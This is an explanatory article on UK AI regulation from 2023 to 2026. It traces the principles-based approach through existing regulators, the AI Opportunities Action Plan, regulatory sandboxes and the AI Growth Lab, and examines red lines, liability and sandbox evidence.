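# The AI Growth Lab in UK AI policy, 2023 to 2026

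## 2023 to 2024: regulating AI through existing regulators

The AI Growth Lab is a UK government scheme in which companies try out AI products with regulators on hand. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government abolished in 2026, proposed it in October 2025 in *AI Growth Lab* (2025) as a way to modify particular rules that impeded AI products. As of December 2026, the scheme is smaller than proposed and operates as an advice service, which opened in June with legal services as its first sector. At the launch, the government stated in *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026) that legal requirements would stay the same.

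The scheme is a late addition to a way of regulating AI that the UK chose in March 2023. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out that choice in a white paper, a formal statement of policy, under the title DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Ministers decided against a new AI regulator and against a general AI Act. Existing regulators would deal with AI wherever it turned up in their own fields, the medicines regulator with diagnostic software and the financial regulator with credit scoring. To keep them roughly in step, DSIT gave them five principles:

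- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably, and somebody should keep checking them for risks throughout their use.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions as far as the risk warrants.
- **Fairness.** Systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
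- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The principles had no legal force of their own. Regulators were to read them alongside the laws they already enforced, issue guidance, and judge for themselves how much each one mattered in their sector. DSIT described AI by two traits, adaptivity (a system learns from data and may do things its programmers did not foresee) and autonomy (it can act without a person directing each step), but did not write a strict legal definition. DSIT thought regulation should depend on how AI was used, so a chatbot that handles complaints for an online clothes shop would not need the same treatment as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients.

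The European Union, by contrast, regulates AI through a single statute, the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses and places duties on the companies behind the high-risk ones.

The government mainly thought it was too early to legislate. Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, wrote in the white paper's foreword that rushing to legislate would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses", and DSIT expected rigid requirements to work badly for a technology that was changing so fast. It worried about small companies in particular, since the vast majority of digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people and have little time for compliance. DSIT also wanted to rely on the expertise of existing regulators. The medicines regulator, for example, already knows how to judge a medical risk, and DSIT thought that adding a new AI regulator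 would cause confusion and conflict. These arguments are sensible, but while the government waits, people depend on whatever law already exists.

### One hospital tool, several regulators

A hospital might buy an AI system that reads the records and symptoms of patients arriving in its emergency department, estimates what is wrong and recommends who should see a doctor first. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) would have to consider whether the software counts as a medical device and, if so, whether it is safe. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, would have an interest in how the hospital and the supplier use patient records. If the tool served some ethnic groups worse than others, the Equality Act 2010 would be relevant, as would the Equality and Human Rights Commission. In England, the Care Quality Commission inspects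 the hospital itself.

All of these bodies have real powers, and some had begun work on AI. The MHRA published a roadmap for AI in medical devices in 2022, and the health service had a joint advice service on AI rules. But if the tool sent a man with a heart attack to the back of the queue, responsibility might lie with the hospital, the supplier, or the company that trained the underlying model. DSIT used an automated triage system as one of its examples, and warned that unclear liability could make it harder for a patient to obtain redress. It nevertheless judged that it was too soon to decide who should be liable. The fifth principle would not have helped this patient much either, because the government's approach created no new rights or routes to redress.

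A further difficulty arises when a supplier builds its tool on a large language model, the kind of general-purpose system behind modern chatbots. DSIT conceded that such models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit.

Cases like this one led to the main objection to the approach, which is that regulators can act only within the powers Parliament has given them, so a risk that falls between two remits may go unregulated. Even when a risk fell within a remit, the regulator had no obligation to apply the five principles to it. Some regulators told DSIT that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles at all. Companies complained of conflicting demands in some places and gaps in others.

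DSIT replied that a central government team would assess AI risks across the economy, look for those that no regulator covered, and suggest changes to regulators' remits or to the law. DSIT also expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, unless its monitoring showed that they were managing without one. The duty would have required a regulator to show that it had taken the principles into account, but the regulator could still have concluded that its sector needed no action.

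The consultation on the white paper drew 409 written responses, according to the law firm Freshfields in *UK staying the course on pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government answered them in February 2024 in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). Many respondents had seen benefits in a statutory duty, but the government preferred to keep the principles non-statutory so that they stayed adaptable, and promised to keep the question under review. It offered regulators £10 million to build their AI expertise, along with guidance on the principles and a review of gaps in their powers. It also asked a number of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. DSIT's own AI staff had grown from about 20 people in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of that year, including the new AI Safety Institute.

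In *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells found "very little movement" since the white paper and a regulatory architecture still "under construction". His criticism seems fair on the question of powers, since a regulator that lacked the authority to deal with some AI risk got only the promise of a review. When the Growth Lab opened in 2026, the law firm Howard Kennedy, in *The UK's AI Growth Lab*, still described uncertainty over how AI fits within overlapping frameworks as a consistent criticism of the UK's approach.

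The government changed its position on the most powerful models. In March 2023 DSIT called it premature to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, and raised only the idea of monitoring the computing power that developers use to train them. Less than a year later it argued for eventually placing binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable models. General-purpose models fit poorly into a system that regulates AI by use. Labour promised a law on such developers in 2024 but has not introduced it.

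### What a sandbox is

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK financial firms, opened the scheme that made the term familiar. A start-up with a new way of sending money abroad, for example, could apply to try it on a limited number of real customers for a few months, with safeguards for those customers. The FCA could grant a restricted licence for the test and explain how its rules applied. In some cases it could also waive or modify one of its own rules, but it could not set aside an Act of Parliament.

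DSIT reported in the white paper that the FCA sandbox had worked with over 800 businesses and sped up their time to market by an estimated 40% on average. The sandbox is still running, and AI has become its most common technology theme. FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 37% of applications across the sandbox and a related support service involve AI, up from 31% in 2025. There are also sandboxes in health, including one for digital mental health technologies that the MHRA announced in November 2026 in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026).

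The FCA's scheme combined two kinds of help that later AI policy separated. In an advisory sandbox, regulators explain how existing rules apply to a product, and every rule stays in force. In a statutory sandbox, the law allows ministers or regulators to modify or suspend specified rules for the participants. Advice is useful to a company that cannot tell whether its product is lawful, but it does very little for one that knows its product is unlawful and wants to show that the rule is out of date.

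Rules in primary legislation, meaning Acts of Parliament, are harder to suspend than rules in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers that an Act gives them. Both Houses debate primary legislation and can amend it line by line. Secondary legislation receives less scrutiny, and Parliament can usually only accept or reject it whole. Ministers can use secondary legislation to alter an Act only if Parliament has given them a power to do so, known as a Henry VIII power. A government that wants its sandbox to lift requirements written into Acts therefore needs either new primary legislation each time or a Henry VIII power, whereas an advisory sandbox needs no new law.

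### From the Vallance review to the AI and Digital Hub

The plan for an AI sandbox shared by several regulators came from Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, who was leading a review of how the UK regulates new technologies. Matt Clifford, who later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, was one of the two outside experts who assisted him on digital technology.

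*Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (Vallance, 2023) found that more than ten regulators had digital technologies within their direct remit, and that their mandates often overlapped and could contradict each other. Vallance also noted that regulators have no clear reward for approving something new, so they tend to put reducing risk ahead of supporting innovation. His first recommendation was a multi-regulator sandbox for AI, to be in operation within six months. It would allow live testing with "a well-defined relaxation of rules" and no risk of fines or liability. At the end of each test, the regulators would have to give the firm a joint decision on rules or licences. He suggested starting with generative AI and AI-based medical devices.

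Ministers accepted all his recommendations that same month. In the *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance’s Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), they undertook to build on the features he had listed, but no longer mentioned relaxing the rules. They described sandboxes as spaces where innovators test ideas and work with regulators on how the rules apply. Later in March, in the white paper, DSIT acknowledged both kinds of sandbox but preferred "customised advice and support", which it thought would bring benefits soonest. It put off the question of a safe test environment until after a planned pilot in a single sector with several regulators.

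In April 2024 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) opened a government-funded pilot, the AI and Digital Hub, thirteen months after Vallance had asked for a sandbox within six months. The DRCF is a joint body of the FCA, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. The Hub gave free, informal, non-binding advice to firms in any sector, but did not suspend any rules. A question had to span the remits of at least two of the four regulators. A question from the supplier of the hospital tool about device safety and patient records would not have qualified, because the MHRA was not a member and only the ICO would have been concerned.

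The DRCF published the Hub's results in *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). The Hub received 30 applications over its year. It gave full responses to nine organisations and partial help to eleven more; the others did not meet the criteria or dropped out of contact. It also published eight anonymised case studies to help other firms. Whittaker's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* lists them, including one on AI in online health forums, where data protection, online safety and consumer law all apply.

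The Hub aimed to answer within eight weeks, but the accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days. Every regulator involved had to approve each draft through its own procedures, and the four regulators differed in how much risk they would accept. Some firms asked about policy that was still in development. Some applicants did not know the rules well enough to frame a question, so staff had to help them. The total cost was £1,269,248, or roughly £63,000 for each of the twenty organisations that received any help. This included the set-up phase and a marketing campaign that received 3.1 million LinkedIn impressions.

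The firms admitted to the Hub seem to have valued it. Participants told the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, which the DRCF commissioned to evaluate the pilot, that they understood their obligations better and had saved time and money. One company made the UK a priority market after receiving the Hub's advice. The evaluators relied on interviews, documents and feedback, so this is good evidence that participants were satisfied but rather weak evidence that products reached the market sooner. They recommended keeping the Hub, expanding it modestly, and adding short, intensive "regulatory sprints" on particular topics.

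The DRCF largely took that advice. On 10 October 2025, the day it published the results, it launched a Thematic Innovation Hub. The hub's first subject was AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Eleven days later, DSIT proposed the AI Growth Lab, which included the relaxation of rules that Vallance had wanted in 2023.

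## January 2025: the AI Opportunities Action Plan

The idea of relaxing rules for AI products returned nine months before the Growth Lab, in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was mostly about computers, data and money. Peter Kyle, Labour's science and technology secretary, commissioned the plan in July 2024, the month Labour took office. He chose Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for the job, as he told Parliament in *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025).

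The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Clifford's report for the UK government, was published on 13 January 2025 and makes 50 recommendations. The UK had strong universities, many start-ups and the headquarters of Google DeepMind, but Kyle warned in the foreword that it could fall behind the United States and China. Clifford feared that other countries would make the important decisions about AI and the UK would merely buy the results. He wanted the UK to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He called spending now an "asymmetric bet", because if AI progress slowed, the country would still have useful tools and better infrastructure, and if it continued, a country with no stake in AI would have little influence over it. This is a good argument for spending on computers and training, but a weaker one for public investment in particular companies, which can fail even while AI thrives.

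Keir Starmer, then prime minister, endorsed the plan the same day. In the official reply, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), ministers agreed with 47 of the 50 recommendations, though many of these agreements were promises to "explore" or "scope" something. They partly agreed with two, on a licensed collection of British media for training AI and on visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. On the last, a reform of copyright law, they said only that they had launched a consultation. The law firm Pinsent Masons slightly overstated the government's support when it reported in *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach* that the government had endorsed all 50.

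### The economic argument

Clifford began with computing power, which developers need both to train AI models and to run them. He expected private companies to own most of the UK's supply. The state would own a small part called the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers and start-ups. Clifford wanted its capacity to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. He assumed that each pound spent on chips would by then buy eight times as much computing power, so the expansion would need only about two and a half times the spending on chips. Even so, the public machines would remain far behind those of the leading companies. According to Clifford, developers trained the most capable models of 2024 with 10,000 times the computing power used in 2019, and he thought similar growth by 2029 was likely.

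Developers also need data that existing models have not been trained on, and public bodies hold a lot of it. Clifford asked the government to identify at least five valuable public datasets and offer them to researchers through a new National Data Library. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, liked the emphasis on good data but pointed out that the plan did not mention the Data (Use and Access) Bill, then before Parliament. The institute also called for a ten-year roadmap for the country's data infrastructure.

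The plan set a target of training tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030. About 46,000 students graduated from AI-related courses in the UK in 2022, more than in any other European country, though Finland produced more per person.

None of this raises living standards unless hospitals, councils and firms use the technology. Clifford told public bodies to look for promising tools, try them cheaply and then spread the ones that worked. His example was a £21 million fund that had bought diagnostic AI for imaging networks covering 66 NHS trusts. He put the possible gain from wider adoption at £400 billion by 2030, citing a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK. DSIT later used OECD research to suggest a gain of £55 billion to £140 billion a year by 2030. The two estimates may measure different things, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely on either.

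Clifford's last argument was that the state should support British AI companies directly, because the leading firms were so far ahead that private investors alone would not pay for a challenger. He wanted the state to invest in companies, lend them computing power and help founders move to the UK, and he compared this with the industrial policy of Japan and Singapore in the 1960s. The government created a Sovereign AI Unit to do this. Pinsent Masons reported that the 2025 spending review set aside up to £500 million for the unit, out of more than £2 billion for carrying out the plan. UK AI firms raised £6 billion from investors in 2025, according to the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: infographic* (2026), so the unit can affect a few companies but hardly the whole sector.

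### AI Growth Zones

Data centres need land, planning permission and a lot of electricity, and in the UK all three can take years to secure. The plan therefore proposed AI Growth Zones, where the government would speed up planning decisions and grid connections for data centres. Ministers chose Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority is based, as the first zone. They wanted a private partner to build a data centre there with 100 megawatts of capacity, rising to 500.

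By January 2026 there were five zones, with the other four in the North East, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. The UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), credited them with "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and "creating more than 15,000 jobs". A ministerial statement on the same day, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026), was more cautious about jobs, saying that the zones "are expected to support up to 15,000 jobs".

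Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* notes that the figures for AI Growth Zones mainly describe commitments and forecasts. Building had progressed in some places, with a £300 million financing package for data centres in Lanarkshire, but an analysis of planning data in August 2026 found patchy activity across the zones. Data centres also employ few people once they are running. The developers of a £10 billion campus in Northumberland expect 400 full-time jobs on the site, or one for every £25 million. When asked how many of the forecast jobs were in construction, permanent operation or the wider economy, the government said it had made no specific assumptions about the nature or location of indirect jobs.

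Besides jobs, host areas get up to £5 million per zone for local AI projects, and English councils keep all the additional business rates for 25 years. It is too early to tell how much of the investment would have come without the scheme.

### What the plan asked of regulators

Clifford called the UK's existing approach to AI regulation "a source of strength". He did not propose a general AI Act, and he left AI products to the regulators that already covered them. But he wanted those regulators to do much more to bring AI into use. Five of his recommendations dealt with this directly:

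| Clifford's recommendation | The government's answer, January 2025 | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund regulators to build up their AI skills | Departments would ask their regulators what they needed before the 2025 spending review | A £3.6 million AI Capability Fund and an £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund |
| Put safe AI innovation into departments' strategic guidance to regulators | Agreed, where departments saw a problem and the law allowed such guidance | Regulators were due to publish AI plans in response to guidance |
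| Speed up AI in priority sectors through "pro-innovation initiatives like regulatory sandboxes" | The Regulatory Innovation Office, a new government unit, would help to choose the sectors | A call for evidence on the Growth Lab, and new sandbox work at the MHRA and FCA |
| Require all regulators to report yearly on how they had enabled AI innovation | Departments would "request" reports from regulators with significant AI activity | Yearly reports still to come |
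| Support AI assurance, meaning checks on whether systems work as their makers claim | Agreed, with new money depending on spending reviews | An £11 million fund due to open in spring, and a measurement centre at the National Physical Laboratory |

DSIT later presented the Growth Lab as delivering the sandbox recommendation. In that recommendation, Clifford suggested sandboxes for products such as drones, robots and driverless vehicles, but did not mention suspending any rules.

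In its discussion of yearly reporting, the AI Opportunities Action Plan said that regulators might still lack the incentive to promote innovation, a complaint Vallance had also made in 2023. If the evidence supported this, the government should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". The body could issue pilot licences for AI products "that override sector regulations", and would take on liability for all the related risks. For example, it could have let a hospital try an AI triage tool that broke a medical device rule, and would have been liable if the tool misjudged a patient. This would have settled the question of liability that the 2023 white paper left open, but taxpayers would have borne the risk.

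The government marked this recommendation "Agree", but its response addressed only the reports, not the licences. Pinsent Masons immediately interpreted the licence idea as a route to more centralised regulation. When DSIT proposed modifying rules for selected products in October 2025, it cited Clifford's milder recommendation, although the proposal was much closer to his override licence.

The rail and road regulator, ORR (2026), responded to the government's request for plans and reports with an AI plan built around four steps from the commissioning letter. Regulators were to explain how existing rules apply to AI, make their approval processes work for AI products, consider releasing anonymised or synthetic data, and create sandboxes "where beneficial". ORR will describe its progress in its usual annual reporting.

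Labour therefore kept the structure of 2023 but changed what it asked regulators to do with it. Clifford's chapter on regulation refers to the growth duty, the legal duty on many regulators to have regard to economic growth, but not to the white paper's five principles. It suggests judging regulators by how quickly they publish guidance and decide on licences, and by how much they spend on AI work. A regulator could do well on all these measures while missing a harmful product. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan*, saw a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". The shift was one of degree, since the Conservatives had called their own approach "pro-innovation". Labour went further than the Conservatives on the most powerful models, saying it would consult on a law.

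### Thirty-eight of fifty

A year after the plan, on 29 January 2026, the government announced that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. The other 12 included work in progress and work that nobody had started.

The meaning of "met" is less clear, because the review gives no test for it and refers readers to a public dashboard. According to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, Number 10's own data science team built the dashboard, so the government was assessing its own progress. The review also refers sometimes to meeting "actions" and sometimes to meeting "commitments against" actions, which can be quite different. For example, Clifford asked for a faster way for public bodies to buy AI, but ministers committed themselves to "scope and understand options", which they could do without any public body buying AI faster.

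Some of the progress was real. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, already under way when Clifford reported, opened in July 2025. Public AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs in a year (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second). The target for 2030 is 420, twenty times the 2025 level. In June 2026 ministers announced a £750 million national AI supercomputer, due to start work in 2030 (University of Bristol, *UK Sovereign AI*). In the health service, AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays. Companies had delivered a million AI training courses towards a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030, though the number of courses is weak evidence of how much people learned.

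Regulation lagged behind. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government had met only half of the recommendations in that area, and that sandboxes were among those still in progress. Another law firm, CMS, reported from the dashboard in *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) that work on the copyright reform had not begun. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, described the anniversary as "a predictable flurry of reassurance". The trade body techUK welcomed the breadth of the work but titled its response *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026).

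### Growth and protection

The plan gave regulators reasons to help AI products reach the market but gave the public no new rights against those products. Lewis Silkin complained more broadly that a year of promises had "yielded little by way of binding AI legislation". It blamed a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation discourages other governments from acting, and expected companies to rely on contracts as their main defence against AI risks. A contract can protect a hospital that buys a faulty triage tool, but it does much less for the patient, who has not signed it. In *The UK government wants to unleash AI’s huge potential* (2025), Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey welcomed the plan but warned of its implications for safety and privacy.

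Ministers replied that protection and growth support each other, because people will not use AI they do not trust. They promised strong privacy safeguards for the National Data Library, funded assurance, and pointed to the AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models. Clifford had also asked the government to protect people from "the most significant risks" and to consider marginalised groups, so long as this did not block the benefits. Much of this is sensible, and good testing should stop some faulty products before they hurt anyone, but these measures do not help people whom an AI system has already harmed.

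### The October 2026 package

By the autumn of 2026, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister, and Lord Vallance, who led a new AI Taskforce, reported directly to him. On 24 October, ahead of the Budget, Burnham's chancellor, John Healey, announced an AI package worth more than £600 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). By Budget day, four days later, the total for AI safety and British technology firms had passed £700 million (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

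Some of Healey's policies directly continue Clifford's plan. Healey added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, backed chip design in Edinburgh and a centre for AI talent in Manchester, and argued, as Clifford had, that the UK should not depend on technology from abroad.

Much more of the money went to security than one would expect from Clifford's plan. The largest item was £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so a British security project will rely partly on American companies. A further £70 million will pay for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure.

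Jobs also received more attention. Clifford had treated them mainly as a matter of skills and retraining, and had admitted that nobody knew exactly how or when AI would change the labour market. In January 2026, ministers set up a unit on the future of work, with advisers from business and trade unions. Healey then promised £10 million a year to study how AI will affect employment. Koopman (2026), in *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*, also reported an extra £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute, which will examine productivity and jobs. Days earlier, Barclays had announced 5,000 job cuts in an efficiency drive involving AI. This research is useful, but the government will eventually have to do more to keep the promise not to "leave workers behind".

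The package also included a £60 million National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British computer systems. As part of it, the government will do the "scoping" for a regulatory sandbox to help infrastructure operators, public bodies and companies deploy such agents. The Treasury did not say whether the sandbox would suspend any rules or only offer advice. The difference could matter a good deal for this technology. For example, an agent that pursued an attacker into somebody else's computer might commit an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and a regulator's advice would not make that lawful.

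## October 2025 to December 2026: the AI Growth Lab

On 21 October 2025, DSIT asked businesses, regulators and the public for views on a sandbox covering the whole economy. Selected firms would be able to sell or use AI products that current rules hindered. Some of these rules assume that a person will do the work, and others that a product will stay the same after it goes on sale. Most UK sandboxes only gave advice, and DSIT thought this was not enough.

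DSIT said that 60% of businesses responding to an earlier call for evidence had called regulation a barrier to adopting AI. Firms unhappy with regulation are more likely to answer such a call, so the share among all businesses is probably lower.

### How a pilot would work

DSIT gave delivery robots as one example. Some of the laws on what may use a pavement date from 1835, and no specific framework covers small robots. Under the proposal, Parliament would first pass an Act allowing ministers to create sandboxes. Ministers could then use secondary legislation to set up a sandbox for delivery robots, specifying which rules it changed and for how long. A robot company would apply for a licence setting the conditions of its trial. The licence might restrict the robots to certain streets and require the company to report every collision. The lab would supervise the trial and could end it at any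 time. All other rules would still apply, and a pedestrian injured by a robot could still sue.

If the trial went well, DSIT wanted a quick way to change the rule for everyone, because a company's product could otherwise become unlawful as soon as the trial ended. New guidance might be enough in some cases. Where the law itself had to change, DSIT was considering giving ministers a power to change it by secondary legislation.

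DSIT suggested two ways of running the lab. In one, central government would operate a single lab, with regulators on an oversight committee. DSIT thought this would suit products that many sectors could use, and the lab could draw on what the AI Security Institute knew about advanced AI. In the other, a lead regulator would run each sandbox, which DSIT thought would work better in highly regulated fields. The MHRA, for example, knows far more about medical devices than a new central lab would. But Vallance and Clifford had both complained that regulators have little incentive to approve new things. A central lab would have too much incentive to approve them, because people would judge it by how many pilots it started.

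DSIT used the term "red lines" for protections that no pilot could modify. The Act would specify these, and DSIT intended them to include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights. However, DSIT left safety out of its examples of rules that pilots could not modify, in the questionnaire at the end of the same document. The omission may just have been careless drafting, but safety is also the red line DSIT would have had most trouble keeping.

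### The radiology example

The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations govern medical X-rays and CT scans. As DSIT described them, they create three legally accountable roles, and an identifiable, registered professional must fill each one. A professional must decide that a scan will do the patient more good than the radiation does harm. A professional must also interpret the scan and report the results. Software cannot hold a professional registration or be legally accountable, so it cannot fill any of these roles. Since a 2024 update, the regulations have allowed AI to assist, for example by flagging a possible tumour or drafting a report, but a human must still be responsible for the reading.

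If a hospital wanted software to report on routine chest X-rays by itself, a pilot would temporarily suspend the requirement for a human reader for that software in that hospital. A professional could still decide whether each patient needed an X-ray. But if the software found nothing wrong, the patient would go home without any clinician having looked at the image.

DSIT did not say who would be accountable if the software missed a tumour during a pilot. At present it is the professional who reported the scan. DSIT promised that people's existing routes to redress would stay the same, but an NHS patient has no contract with the hospital and would usually have to show that somebody was negligent. The hospital could reply that it had used the software as the licence allowed, and the manufacturer could reply that its software made fewer mistakes than most radiologists. The licence could settle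 this by making one of them liable for every missed finding. Clifford had suggested that a central body take on the liability, but DSIT did not include this in its proposal.

The pilot also seems to cross the red line on safety. DSIT described the regulations as laws "designed to protect patients from unnecessary exposure", so they are almost certainly safety provisions. The rule about who reads a scan protects patients too, since a misread scan can lead to a missed cancer, or to a second scan with a second dose of radiation. The pilot would therefore still affect a safety provision if, as DSIT could argue, it suspended only that rule and kept the rule that someone must justify the radiation.

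A better reply is that the red line should protect patients' safety, not every safety rule. A pilot could then suspend a rule as long as patients ended up at least as safe. This is sensible, but the red line would no longer exclude anything in advance. Somebody would have to judge whether the software is safe enough, which is what the pilot is meant to find out.

DSIT's example from finance has a similar problem. Independent financial advisers cannot lawfully recommend an investment unless they can explain the recommendation, which limits their use of opaque AI models. A duty to explain advice to customers looks very much like a consumer protection, and consumer protections are another red line.

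Keeping the radiology rule also has drawbacks. The UK government reported in *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) that nearly 750,000 imaging cases had waited more than four weeks for a report over the past year, 31% more than the year before. Demand for imaging is growing by about 7% a year and the radiology workforce by a projected 3.9%. At those rates, there would be about 16% more scans for each member of staff after five years. The government also said that every four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around 10%. Most of the delayed scans presumably do not show cancer, so the 10% figure does not apply to all of them, but late reports probably harm some patients.

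The government also cited research in which AI did better than 78% to 90% of radiologists on "certain prediction tasks", which are only part of a radiologist's job. Hospitals can test the software's accuracy without changing any law, by running it alongside radiologists who still report every scan. Suspending the rule becomes useful after that, to learn how much time hospitals save when no clinician checks the result.

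### Do sandboxes work?

DSIT cited a 2023 OECD paper on regulatory sandboxes in AI for two figures on their benefits. It repeated the white paper's claim of a 40% faster route to market, and added that companies in the Growth Lab could expect 6.6 times more investment than without it.

The 40% figure comes from financial services. Elsewhere in the same document, DSIT attributed it to the FCA's Innovate project, which includes the FCA's sandbox, and to a comparison with standard authorisations (the FCA's permission for a firm to do business). The figure is therefore some evidence that financial firms started sooner when the FCA helped them, but little evidence of how quickly a medical AI product would reach patients. The FCA also chooses which firms to admit to its sandbox, and a firm with a well-prepared product would probably have moved faster than average without that help.

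Selection is a bigger problem for the investment figure. Nobody can tell whether a sandbox multiplied a firm's investment by 6.6 without knowing what the firm would have raised outside it. Investors and regulators look for many of the same things, such as a new product and competent managers, so firms in a sandbox should raise more money than others even if the sandbox does nothing for them. A fair test would compare the firms that got in with similar firms that narrowly missed out, but DSIT described no such comparison. An effect this large would be extraordinary for any government programme, so the claim needs much stronger evidence than a footnote.

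Even if both figures are right, they are not evidence for suspending laws. DSIT cited the FCA's results as evidence that sandboxes making "statutory modifications" bring exceptional returns. But the FCA could never waive an Act, and much of its help was advice, so its results may support an advisory sandbox just as well. DSIT's other example was an innovation hub in Singapore whose participants had reported significant increases in later investment, but DSIT gave no number. By May 2026 the UK government was claiming only that the FCA's project had helped firms launch faster and raise more capital.

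The call for evidence closed on 7 January 2026. DSIT asked openly about the lab's disadvantages, but its first question on the lab was how much easier the lab would make developing or adopting AI, and respondents could not choose "harder". The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner sent an official reply, *Response to the AI Growth Lab call for evidence* (2026). DSIT promised to publish a summary of all the responses. In June, the UK government chose legal services as the lab's first sector. It cited the evidence it had gathered as support but did not describe that evidence.

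### The Regulating for Growth Bill

In 2026 the government split the Growth Lab in two. It put the power to suspend rules into a planned law, the Regulating for Growth Bill, and turned the rest into an advice service that needed no new law.

The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans, announced the bill on 13 May. The bill's sandbox powers would extend well beyond AI. In July, the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) listed the AI Growth Lab as one of several planned uses of these powers, along with medicines and medical devices, autonomous ships and pavement delivery robots.

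That month the government also published *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses. Ministers would identify a law that was holding back innovation and legislate for a sandbox before businesses could apply. A start-up that needed one rule lifted would have to persuade ministers to act, wait for the legislation and then apply alongside any rivals that wanted the same exemption. This process is easier for large companies. The guide promised time limits, the ability to pause or stop a test, and "clear responsibilities and protections set out upfront", which could settle who would be liable in a radiology pilot.

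The government has become vaguer about the red lines. DSIT's 2025 list included safety and intellectual property as well as the "protections for consumers, workers and human rights" that the government named in May 2026. The July guide promised more generally to maintain "standards and protections". This doesn't mean that ministers plan to give up on safety, and they insisted in May that the bill was "not about deregulation". But red lines would be much more secure in an Act, which ministers cannot easily change, than in a briefing note.

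The bill would also strengthen the growth duty for leading regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency. Ministers would gain the power to issue "strategic steers" defining what growth means in each regulator's field. Regulators would still have to put their core duties first, but a regulator might have to decide whether to stop a risky pilot while ministers were pressing it to support innovation.

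The power to make successful changes permanent is likely to cause the most argument. Using secondary legislation to change a rule in an Act requires a Henry VIII power. Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, a commentary on the plan, praised this part as "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", arguing that ordinary law-making cannot keep up with technology. It also warned that sandboxes could make the rulebook more complicated.

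There is a good case for speed, because a new Act has to compete for parliamentary time with everything else the government wants to pass. Ministers could also show Parliament the results of a real trial, which they cannot do for most secondary legislation. The objection is that Parliament could rarely amend the change, and would have to judge it on evidence from the government that had set up the pilot. The results also might not carry over, because a pilot involves a few selected firms under close supervision, and once the rule has changed, any firm can do the same thing without that supervision. For example, a hospital that volunteers for a radiology pilot probably has staff who understand the software well, while one that buys it three years later may not.

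Publishing an independent evaluation of each pilot before Parliament voted would meet much of this objection. In 2025 DSIT asked about a statutory committee of regulators and independent experts. The government has since promised evaluation and transparency, but does not seem to have promised an independent evaluator.

In *Taming Leviathan* (2026), John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former Labour minister, argue that many existing regulators struggle with disruptive business models. They propose a new statutory body, the UK Innovation Office, to oversee trials under modified rules in every sector and deliver the reforms when trials succeed. The office would resemble DSIT's central model. It could gain experience that no single regulator has, but it would also have an interest in declaring its own trials a success.

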